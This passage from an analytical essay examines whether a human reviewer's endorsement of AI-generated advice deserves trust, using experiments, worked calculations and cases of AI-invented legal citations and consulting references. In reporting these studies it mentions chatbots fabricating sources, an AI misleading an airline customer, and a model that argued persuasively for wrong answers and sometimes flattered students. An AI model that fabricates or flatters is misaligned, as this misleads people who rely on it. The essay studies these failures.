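| Bracic and colleagues, visits about a rash | Not tested | Chosen more |
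| Zhu and colleagues, heart monitor | Not tested | Trusted more |

The smartwatch study fits less well, because trust rose even though the provider only verified the AI's results. Patients may see a monitor as an instrument that a doctor reads, but a chatbot as a competing source of advice.

Another possible explanation is that people care more about the source when they have to act. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it, but showed no clear preference when rating it as bystanders. The bank's customers had money at stake, while participants in the medical experiments rated answers to other people's questions. But this can't be the whole explanation, since those participants did prefer the "human" answers.

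Another bystander experiment suggests how much trust a human name could add. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg told 1,502 US adults that advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point credibility scale, participants rated the human nurse's advice at 3.53, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. No participant saw AI advice that a nurse had reviewed, but if a reviewer's name could make AI advice at most as credible as a nurse's own, it would add no more than 0.3 to 0.4 points.

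The content of the advice mattered about as much. Accurate advice that went against common sense scored 3.12, compared with 3.46 for advice that fitted it, and a nurse's name did not narrow that gap. A human name also doesn't reassure everyone equally. People who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less benevolent.

### When a name hides bad advice

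The most worrying result in the experiment on fallacies is that a human name raised ratings only for flawed comments. Participants rated the logic of sound comments at about 3.8 out of 5 whatever the label. They rated flawed comments at 2.5 when the label said AI and at about 3.4 when it said either a human or a human with AI assistance. The human name therefore removed more than half of the penalty for flawed logic.

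Participants who saw those two labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically. If a doctor's name has the same effect on patients, they may stop looking for mistakes that the doctor has missed. However, comments on news stories differ greatly from medical advice, and half of these comments were flawed, a far higher share than patients would see in messages from a clinic.

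People do sometimes respond to how a professional uses AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, by Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, reports two German experiments in which 1,059 people imagined being patients at eye consultations. They trusted the doctor's decision less if an AI system had suggested a diagnosis than if it had only highlighted features of the images (5.00 against 5.37 out of 7 in the first study). In the second study, this difference disappeared if the doctor had examined the images before seeing the AI's output.

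That is a sensible reaction, given how much professionals shift towards an AI's answer once they have seen it. But these participants knew the order of events because the researchers described it. A real patient who sees a doctor's name under a message can't tell whether the doctor formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. The differences in trust also didn't clearly carry over to willingness to follow the advice.

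### The Koko episode

Disclosure can also change how people feel about messages they have already received. In January 2023, Rob Morris, a co-founder of the online peer-support service Koko, described on Twitter an experiment with GPT-3. The model drafted replies to people seeking emotional support, and peer helpers could edit the drafts or send them unchanged. About 4,000 people received support this way. Morris reported that recipients rated these messages more highly than messages people had written alone, and that response times fell by half.

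Koko withdrew the feature soon afterwards. Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped to write the messages: "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty." Many readers were angry because Koko appeared to have experimented on distressed people without their consent. Morris replied that users had opted in and knew about the feature. If so, it is unclear who learned of the machine's role only later, and when. His posts gave no ratings from before and after disclosure, so this anecdote can't show how far trust fell.

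Recipients could reasonably have valued the messages less. Part of the comfort in a kind message is that somebody took the trouble to write it, so a recipient who learns that nobody did loses some of that comfort, even if every word is the same. But whether a drug dose is right doesn't depend on who typed it.

Professionals also rate advice more highly when they think a person wrote it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing its source. Their guesses about the source were about as accurate as chance, but they rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it. The belief may have raised the ratings, or clinicians may have assumed the advice they liked came from an expert.

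### How much trust an endorsement earns

An endorsement should raise a recipient's trust only as much as the check makes the advice more likely to be right. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 10% are wrong. A reviewer withholds 35% of the wrong answers and sends everything else. Recipients then get 965 answers, of which 900 are right. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93.3%, so the reviewer's name should raise trust by 3.3 percentage points.

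In general, if a share e of answers is wrong, and the reviewer withholds a share c of those and no good ones, the accuracy of what remains is

(1 − e)/(1 − ec)

| Accuracy of the AI | After a reviewer who catches 35% | After a reviewer who catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.2% | 95.9% |
| 90% | 93.3% | 98.9% |
| 95% | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

A reviewer's endorsement of a very accurate AI system can't justify much extra trust, however careful the reviewer is, because there are few errors left to catch. People may not take this into account. Bracic and colleagues report the effect of a clinician's presence averaged over every level of AI performance, so their results don't show whether people cared less about the clinician when the AI was better than a specialist.

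Odds also show what a signature is worth. Before review, the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1. The reviewer approves every right answer and 65% of wrong ones, so an approval multiplies the odds by 1/0.65, or about 1.5. The odds are then nearly 14 to 1, which is again 93.3%. If a reviewer approves everything, the signature carries no information because the odds stay at 9 to 1.

The same multiplication applies to someone who trusts the AI too little. A person who thinks an answer has a 68% chance of being right should raise that to 77% after such a reviewer approves it. The bank's customers followed 68% of the AI's advice and 79% of the banker's, so they behaved roughly as if the banker were a reviewer of this kind. (How often people follow advice is only a rough measure of how likely they think it is to be right.) But the bankers' final advice was right on seven of the ten loans, the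 same number as the AI's.

Customers had no way to know that, and a patient doesn't know whether a doctor spent five minutes or five seconds on a message. A label that says only that a provider has verified the result would look the same in both cases. Nicholson Price, a law professor who worked on the Michigan study of visits about a rash, says in Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?* that health systems shouldn't assume clinicians will always have the time or skill to oversee AI in each encounter.

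### The bank's figures in the break-even formula

An endorsement can raise trust by more than it deserves and still leave people safer. Put into the formula given earlier, the bank's reliance figures give this minimum catch rate for a reviewer who spoils no good answers:

1 − 68.3/79.2 ≈ 14%

If 5% of the AI's answers are harmful and the reviewer spoils 1% of the good ones, the threshold rises to about 33%. The physicians in the CORA experiment caught about 34% of CORA's errors, which would easily clear the earlier threshold but only just clear this one. But they also ended up wrong on about 10% of the questions that CORA got right. With that spoil rate and CORA's error rate, the threshold would be about 87%.

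The bankers didn't reach their own threshold either. On the ten loans that customers saw, they corrected one of the AI's three wrong recommendations (33%) and made one of its seven right ones wrong. At that error rate, they needed to correct 47% of the wrong recommendations to reach the threshold. At the reliance rates above, the average customer would follow about 0.3 more wrong recommendations and 0.8 more right ones with the banker's name attached. That is a net benefit if right and wrong recommendations matter equally, but ten loans are far too few to establish how often bankers correct or introduce errors.

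These thresholds are only illustrative, mainly because the bank's reliance figures come from correct advice, and the results on fallacies suggest that a human name may increase reliance on bad advice more than on good advice. Suppose it raises reliance on good answers from 70% to 75%, but on harmful ones from 40% to 60%. Even a reviewer who spoiled no good answers would have to catch a third of the harmful ones to break even, because only harmful answers count in this calculation.

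The reliance figures also include people who would have made the same decision anyway. Advice to invest doesn't harm a customer who had already decided to invest. On the four loans with identical advice, the AI's advice produced no net change in decisions, while the banker's moved them about 14 points towards the advice. If wrong advice worked the same way, the AI alone would do almost no harm, but also almost no good, because it would change almost nobody's mind. Practically any error that got past the banker would then make matters worse.

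Reliance on AI has probably changed since the customers made their choices in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. If people come to follow an AI's advice as readily as a banker's, the first threshold falls from 14% to zero.

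## Can people judge AI advice for themselves?

People who see only the text of an AI's answer can tell right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance. They do better if they already know something about the subject, or if they soon find out whether the answer was right. Most people who ask for advice have neither advantage. If recipients could spot bad advice themselves, there would be less need for an intermediary to catch it.

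### What the model knows and what the reader can tell

The probability a language model assigns to its answer often gives some indication of whether the answer is right. On multiple-choice questions, answers with a high probability are right more often than the others. Chatbots don't usually show this probability, so users have to judge an answer by its wording.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right. They showed 301 people in the US a series of questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

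For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers.

The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Current models do far better on questions like these, but their remaining errors may be no easier to spot.

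People trusted an answer more if it began "I am sure" than if it began "I am not sure", which is sensible if the wording reflects the model's internal probability. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They picked out the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time when they saw only an answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

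### The MIT study of medical answers

People show the same weakness when they judge medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

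| Answer | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Share who called it valid | Would follow it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 95% | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 87% | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 81% | 3.68 |

DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) reports that people preferred the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. That goes too far, because the gap between low-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers could be due to chance, as could the differences in willingness to follow the advice.

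The two AI rows are more informative about calibrated trust than the comparison with doctors. Trust was only 0.2 points out of 5 lower when physicians judged the AI's advice mostly doubtful than when they judged it mostly accurate.

The AI may have done so well because participants found its answers easier to understand. Length doesn't explain the result, since the AI's answers were no longer than the doctors'. In one example, a doctor's reply about taping a football player's fingers is full of misspellings, while GPT-3's reply is tidy but leaves out the doctor's warning not to tape too tightly.

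The study's accuracy labels are a weak point. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the physicians rated its accuracy "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were probably debatable rather than dangerous. Physicians also rated the AI's answers lower when they knew AI had written them. Six other physicians, who didn't know the sources, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. The public's trust may therefore have been less misplaced than the labels suggest.

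### Sources, brands and refusals

An answer can also seem more credible because it mentions evidence. A model can easily write "studies show", but a link at least lets the reader look at the source. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied about 369,000 real exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. The chatbot's answer appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority in 31.9% of cases but included a web address in only 1.33%, though the records may have lost some links.

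Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. Some users in the other 71% may have checked the answer elsewhere, which the chat would not show. A user who only asks the chatbot whether it is sure is still relying on the same source.

A company's name may also make people trust a chatbot's advice more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to chatbots that represent an airline, a clinic or an employer. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot misled a customer although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible.

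Customers can reasonably expect an airline's chatbot to know the airline's rules. A brand is good evidence of accuracy if the company tests its chatbot and pays for its mistakes, but customers can't usually tell whether it does. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) criticize AI companies for marketing their products as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for failures. Researchers have rarely studied branded chatbots in real use, so it is still unclear how much a brand raises trust.

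If a system declines to answer when it is unsure, the answers it does give should deserve more trust. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people see it this way by showing 599 participants a series of true answers, invented answers and, in most groups, refusals.

Participants rated invented answers as less accurate than true ones, but they were more satisfied with an invented answer than with a refusal. They also did not think a system's answers were more accurate if it sometimes refused. Explaining refusals made people more satisfied with them only when refusals were infrequent. A company that trains its chatbot to please users therefore has a reason to let it guess rather than refuse.

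### An assistant that is always wrong

People should be able to judge a chatbot's advice better from experience than from its style. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that tested whether people who use a chatbot learn how much to rely on it.

In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and gave their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, is smoother. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again.

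The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often the student switched to its answer. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about, and the model was correct about half the time.

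The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the model always argued for a wrong answer. The researchers randomly chose which students got feedback. The table shows how often students adopted the model's answer to the fifth question.

| Student's view of the fifth question | Feedback on earlier questions | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
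|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not clearly reduce the model's influence on students (the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance). With feedback, students relied on the model much less, but those who were unsure still switched to its answer 61% of the time, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Given how unsure they were, they would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

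In the table, 67% of students who had seen the model get four questions right then gave up a correct answer after it gave wrong advice. Only 38% did so among students who had used an equally good model without feedback. So feedback protected people from a bad model but made them more likely to follow a good model's rare mistake.

The students had good reason to switch answers. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule for short track records, an adviser who has been right four times out of four has a (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%, chance of being right again. The students had also just learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. Switching failed because the researchers had picked a question on which the student was right.

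Part of the model's influence came from its arguments. Some students in the third experiment got only a one-line hint with the model's answer. On the fifth question, 17% of them adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the model. Across the experiments, a model that flattered the student in its first message was also more likely to persuade the student, though this doesn't prove that the flattery was the cause.

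In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. When participants disagreed with their adviser on the first question, they chose GPT-5's answer over their own 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser's. Trust in the AI therefore started high, and people needed evidence of mistakes to lower it. The human advisers weren't experts, so this result doesn't contradict the bank customers' preference for a banker.

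These experiments probably overstate how easily a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use. The model was told to be as persuasive as possible, and the researchers didn't pay participants for accuracy. Five short conversations in one sitting also differ from months of use.

### Why people rarely get useful feedback on advice

Most people who take advice get much worse feedback than a student who learns the right answer a minute later. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. Other causes can also obscure the results, as when someone follows good career advice and still doesn't get the job. On some questions, such as how to handle a quarrel with a friend, nobody ever settles who was right.

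People also see only what happened after the advice they took, not what would have happened if they had followed other advice. Suppose 90% of people with a certain rash recover within two weeks whatever they do, and a chatbot recommends a useless cream. For nine out of ten users, the cream will seem to work. If a different cream would have cured them in three days, they won't learn that from their own experience. The physicians who tested a worthless drug on invented patients had the same problem, even though they learned each patient's outcome immediately.

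Learning is slower still when errors are rare. If a chatbot gives bad advice 5% of the time, a user who asks 20 questions has a 36% chance of getting no bad advice (0.95^20). If only a quarter of the bad advice causes a problem that the user notices and traces to the chatbot, the chance of noticing nothing wrong after 20 questions rises to 78%.

Some tasks do give quick feedback. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code and gets an error message knows within seconds that something is wrong and can test another version. But the programmer may not notice a mistake that produces no error message, such as adding up the wrong column.

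People who come to trust AI on such tasks may also trust it on others. Watching a chatbot fix 50 spreadsheet formulas gives someone good evidence that it can fix spreadsheets, but much weaker evidence that it can correctly identify which drugs are safe to take together.

### When people trust AI too little

People also reject good advice. In one experiment in *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 40 people rated their trust in health answers at 3.80 out of 5 when the answers were labelled as human-written and 3.67 when they were labelled as AI-written. Yet they trusted answers actually written by GPT-4o more than those written by health professionals (3.85 against 3.62). The same person may therefore trust a chatbot too little or too much, depending on whether they notice the label or the text.

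People also follow AI advice less when they are confident in their own answer. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 35.9% when they were surest. This helps people whose confidence is justified. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, so this figure would be lower for everyday questions.

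People can judge AI advice to some extent on subjects they know, though they need advice least on those subjects. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that people who were 90% sure of their answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to defer to the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. For people who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point.

People often act differently from what they say about AI. Industrial users in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) generally found a chatbot more useful than a dashboard but were not more confident in it. The mismatch was starker among the students who followed an assistant they had rated 2.5 out of 7. There is weaker evidence that people follow AI less than they say they trust it. In the MIT study, participants rated accurate AI answers as clearly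 more trustworthy than doctors' answers but weren't clearly more willing to follow them.

People may well check AI advice more carefully when the stakes are high. In KFF's poll, more than half of those who had used AI for physical-health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. But they may have wanted treatment or planned to see a doctor anyway, rather than gone to check the advice.

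Experiments haven't settled whether people's trust in AI advice depends on how risky the topic is. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared riskier topics with safer ones. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) did compare general health questions with questions about symptoms and treatments, and found no difference in trust. However, their participants were rating information for a study, not making decisions about their own treatment.

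### What helps people judge

The easiest remedy is a general warning, such as the line under many chatbots saying that they can make mistakes, but this seems to have little effect. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with the standard warning as without it. In another trial, by Spearing and colleagues, warning people about AI as a source made them more sceptical of it in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

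Jones and colleagues also told their participants that "the advisor may not always be correct". Students who got no feedback and felt unsure still adopted the advisor's answer about nine times in ten. Everyone saw the warning, so the experiments don't show whether it had any effect.

A warning may make people follow less AI advice without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and people follow 80% of them whether they are right or wrong. They follow 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones. If a warning lowers the rate to 60% for both kinds, they follow 540 right answers and 60 wrong ones. That is 20 fewer wrong answers but also 180 fewer right ones, and 90% of the answers they follow are still right.

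Now suppose the chatbot flags half of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones as doubtful. If people follow 80% of the unflagged answers and 20% of the flagged ones, they follow 693 right answers and 50 wrong ones. That is more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the general warning.

Hedging helps only if it is selective in this way. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the advice, but no more accurate. It also cites a study in which an AI's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. Giving more weight to accuracy is sensible where people can observe it.

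Steyvers and colleagues estimated how people would judge a model's answers if its wording matched its internal probabilities. They used only the ratings from cases where the wording already matched, such as an "I am not sure" on an answer with a low internal probability. In those cases, people's trust matched the answers' accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

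However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one, and most participants knew little about the subjects. When people in these experiments overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Patients have one advantage over these participants, because they can call a pharmacist when they learn that an answer is doubtful.

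Explaining why an AI is unsure may have little effect on how people respond to its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people. Participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but an explanation of its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

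Explaining an AI's answer can do harm. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues also review, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers. This is probably because sources make answers easier to check, while explanations make answers seem complete. A source helps only if it supports the claim and the reader can tell whether it does, and the physicians who used CORA often couldn't tell.

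People may do better still if they know where a system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people spot its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three tasks. Somebody has to identify those failures first and update the descriptions when the model changes.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Earlier research found that this can reduce overreliance, though it takes more effort. In 2025, Bo and colleagues tested a version of this with 400 people working on logic problems and numerical estimates. Some participants saw advice that implied the answer without stating it, so they had to work it out. Others saw a standing disclaimer, or highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest.

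All three methods reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't make people better at choosing which advice to follow. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI or ignoring it when they shouldn't have.

A willingness to think hard may still matter more than knowledge of the subject. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, while those who rated themselves as more expert were not. But being hard to persuade is useful only when the adviser is wrong, and the analysis doesn't show that these students were more easily persuaded when the AI was right.

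## Does responsibility make intermediaries check?

Responsibility makes some intermediaries check AI-generated work, but not reliably. A US lawyer who files an invented citation can lose the case, the client and the right to practise. Even so, by October 2026 a public database listed 587 US court decisions about lawyers who had relied on material that AI had apparently made up. Nobody knows how many other lawyers checked their work and caught similar errors, so these cases don't show that responsibility has no effect.

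### Why a signature might deserve trust

An intermediary who will be held responsible for mistakes in the advice has a reason to check for them before signing it. A recipient who knows this can reasonably trust the signature, even if she can't judge the advice herself.

Claudia Haupt, a law professor, has developed the second half of this argument. In *Misplaced Trust in Artificial Professional Advice*, Haupt (2026) starts from the fact that clients have to trust a professional's advice because they lack the knowledge to test it. In *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, Haupt (2019) explains that specific legal rules govern what the professional does in the traditional relationship. These rules include licensing and malpractice liability. AI advice has no equivalent set of rules, so someone who trusts a chatbot as she would trust a doctor is relying on protections that don't exist.

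This explains well why a patient might sensibly trust a doctor's message more than an equally fluent one from a chatbot. It applies less well to a message that a chatbot drafted and a doctor signed. The legal rules cover the doctor, but they mostly punish bad advice after it has done harm. They protect the patient beforehand only if the prospect of punishment makes the doctor read the draft properly.

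Court filings are a good place to test whether responsibility makes intermediaries check, because the signer is clearly responsible, anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation, and judges publish what they find.

### Invented citations in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca, and cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, partly for continuing to defend the citations. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by the French lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin.

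The story spread widely, and the programmer Simon Willison suspected it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post about Charlotin's database, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

The database had 982 entries in early March 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad as You Think* (2026). By October it had 2,203, including 1,264 dated 2026, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). An entry is usually a decision in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on content that AI made up. In 933 of the matters, Demir notes, someone cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support, so a lawyer who only confirms that each case exists will miss many errors.

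Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 US entries on 12 October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The split between lawyers and laypeople is weak evidence that responsibility helps. About two-thirds of the US cases come from federal courts, going by the figures in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), and lawyers file most federal civil cases. If lawyers let through as many invented citations per filing as laypeople, who have no licence to lose, they would probably account for most of the entries, but they account for only two in five. Lawyers also have legal training and subscriptions to case databases, though, and laypeople may use AI more, so we can't attribute the whole difference to fear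 of punishment.

### Why the count is not an error rate

A rising count doesn't prove that lawyers are checking less. The number of entries is roughly

AI-assisted filings × share with an error that survives review × share that a court exposes

Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 2% still contain an invented citation, and courts expose a tenth of those, or 20 documents. Three years later, lawyers file 100,000, 1% contain an invented citation, and courts expose a fifth of those, or 200. The number of exposed documents has risen tenfold, although lawyers now let invented citations through half as often.

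Lawyers and litigants seem to use AI far more than they used to. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a study that ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 random federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The detector flagged 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark behind the detector didn't include legal text, and that such detectors often flag human writing as AI-generated.

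If the study is roughly right, an eighteenfold rise in AI use accounts for a good part of the ninetyfold rise in US lawyers' entries since 2023. The remaining factor of five could be because lawyers have become careless, or because judges and opponents have learned to look for fakes. This comparison is rough, since briefs cite far more cases than complaints do. Courts have begun to expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports that judges have admonished lawyers for failing to notice the other side's fake citations, and in at least two cases refused them fees or other relief.

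The count is also only a minimum, because nobody knows how many false filings went unnoticed. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) reports a survey in which nearly 70% of lawyers said they used AI for legal research. If that share held for all of the roughly 1.3 million lawyers in the US, fewer than one in 2,000 of those AI users has appeared in a 2026 entry, though many lawyers never file anything in court.

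Researchers could measure the rate directly, as *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) does for scientific papers. It tracks the share of references that match no known publication, uses the share from before language models as a baseline for ordinary mistakes, and attributes the excess since then to AI. Researchers could apply the same method to random samples of old and new briefs. They would need the baseline because lawyers made citation errors before ChatGPT too. An AI citation checker tested in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found several in older briefs to state supreme courts.

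### Why lawyers with so much to lose don't check

Penalties won't make people check for errors that they don't believe exist. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that in many of them the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools can produce false results. Courts have since become less willing to excuse this ignorance. In February 2026, a federal appeals court pointed to the "numerous news stories" and training sessions on the subject, as AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* recounts.

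Lawyers also have reason to be confused, because companies have marketed some legal research products as free of hallucinations. Demir cites one evaluation in which such products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

Others knew but lacked the time to check, as several have told courts. Half of the 129 firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices, and another 40% had no more than 25 lawyers. Small practices dominate the US profession, so these figures don't prove that they are worse at checking than large ones, but they do have fewer colleagues to read a draft. Time pressure may grow. Joe Patrice, a legal journalist quoted in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), expects AI to push firms from billing by the hour towards billing by the item. A lawyer who earns a fixed fee for a brief has less reason to spend time checking it.

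The amount of checking needed also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models, each of which had been the default in free ChatGPT at some point up to late 2025. Around a quarter of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher one. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

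Financial penalties look small beside these pressures. Among the 587 US entries that involve lawyers, Vaquill found 158 with a penalty above $1 (median $3,000) and 116 with a professional sanction. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 each. If being caught costs $3,000, skipping the check saves money on average unless the chance of being caught is above 20%. If being caught also costs $97,000 in lost clients, the threshold falls to 0.6%. For a lawyer with a reputation to protect, doubling the fine would hardly change this calculation, but raising the chance of being caught would.

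Some penalties are much harsher than the median. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practicing before it for six months. In New York, a judge ended a case because of false citations and ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A client can lose a case this way through no fault of their own. An Ontario lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs, a Canadian record according to an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

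Large firms have more to lose from AI errors and more staff to check for them, but they miss them too. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms on Wall Street, apologised to a bankruptcy court for AI-invented material that opposing lawyers had found in an emergency motion. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm had AI policies and compulsory training, but its lawyers hadn't followed the policies. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* adds that the firm's standard review didn't catch the errors either.

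These cases are a biased sample. When a signer catches a false citation, it never reaches the court or the public record, so the database contains only failures. The cases do show that the threat of punishment can't replace a second reader. In litigation, that reader is the opposing lawyer, who is paid to find mistakes. A patient who receives a message from her doctor has no comparable second reader to check the dose.

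### The Deloitte report

Government consulting has no opposing side either. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, to review the department's computer system for automatically penalising welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The department published Deloitte's report in mid-2025.

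The report cited academic papers that didn't exist and quoted a passage that was not in the federal court judgment it named. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the errors and told Fortune (2025) that he had alerted the media. Deloitte's reviewers had missed them, and apparently the department had too. Rudge knew the field, so a strange title or an unlikely quotation could stand out to him without any special check.

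A corrected version appeared in October 2025, and Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value, according to CFO Dive. The department said some footnotes and references had been wrong but the substance of the review stood. That may be true, but the invented sources give readers good reason to ask how the firm reached its conclusions.

In a letter to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". The firm therefore had a checking procedure, as well as a valuable reputation and a government client, but none of these led anyone to look up the references. One bad report doesn't show how often this happens, since Deloitte writes a great many. But the department had paid for an independent review, and the review owed much of its credibility to the firm's reputation.

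### Laws that reward human review

Several legislatures have passed laws that assume review works. Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must disclose that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

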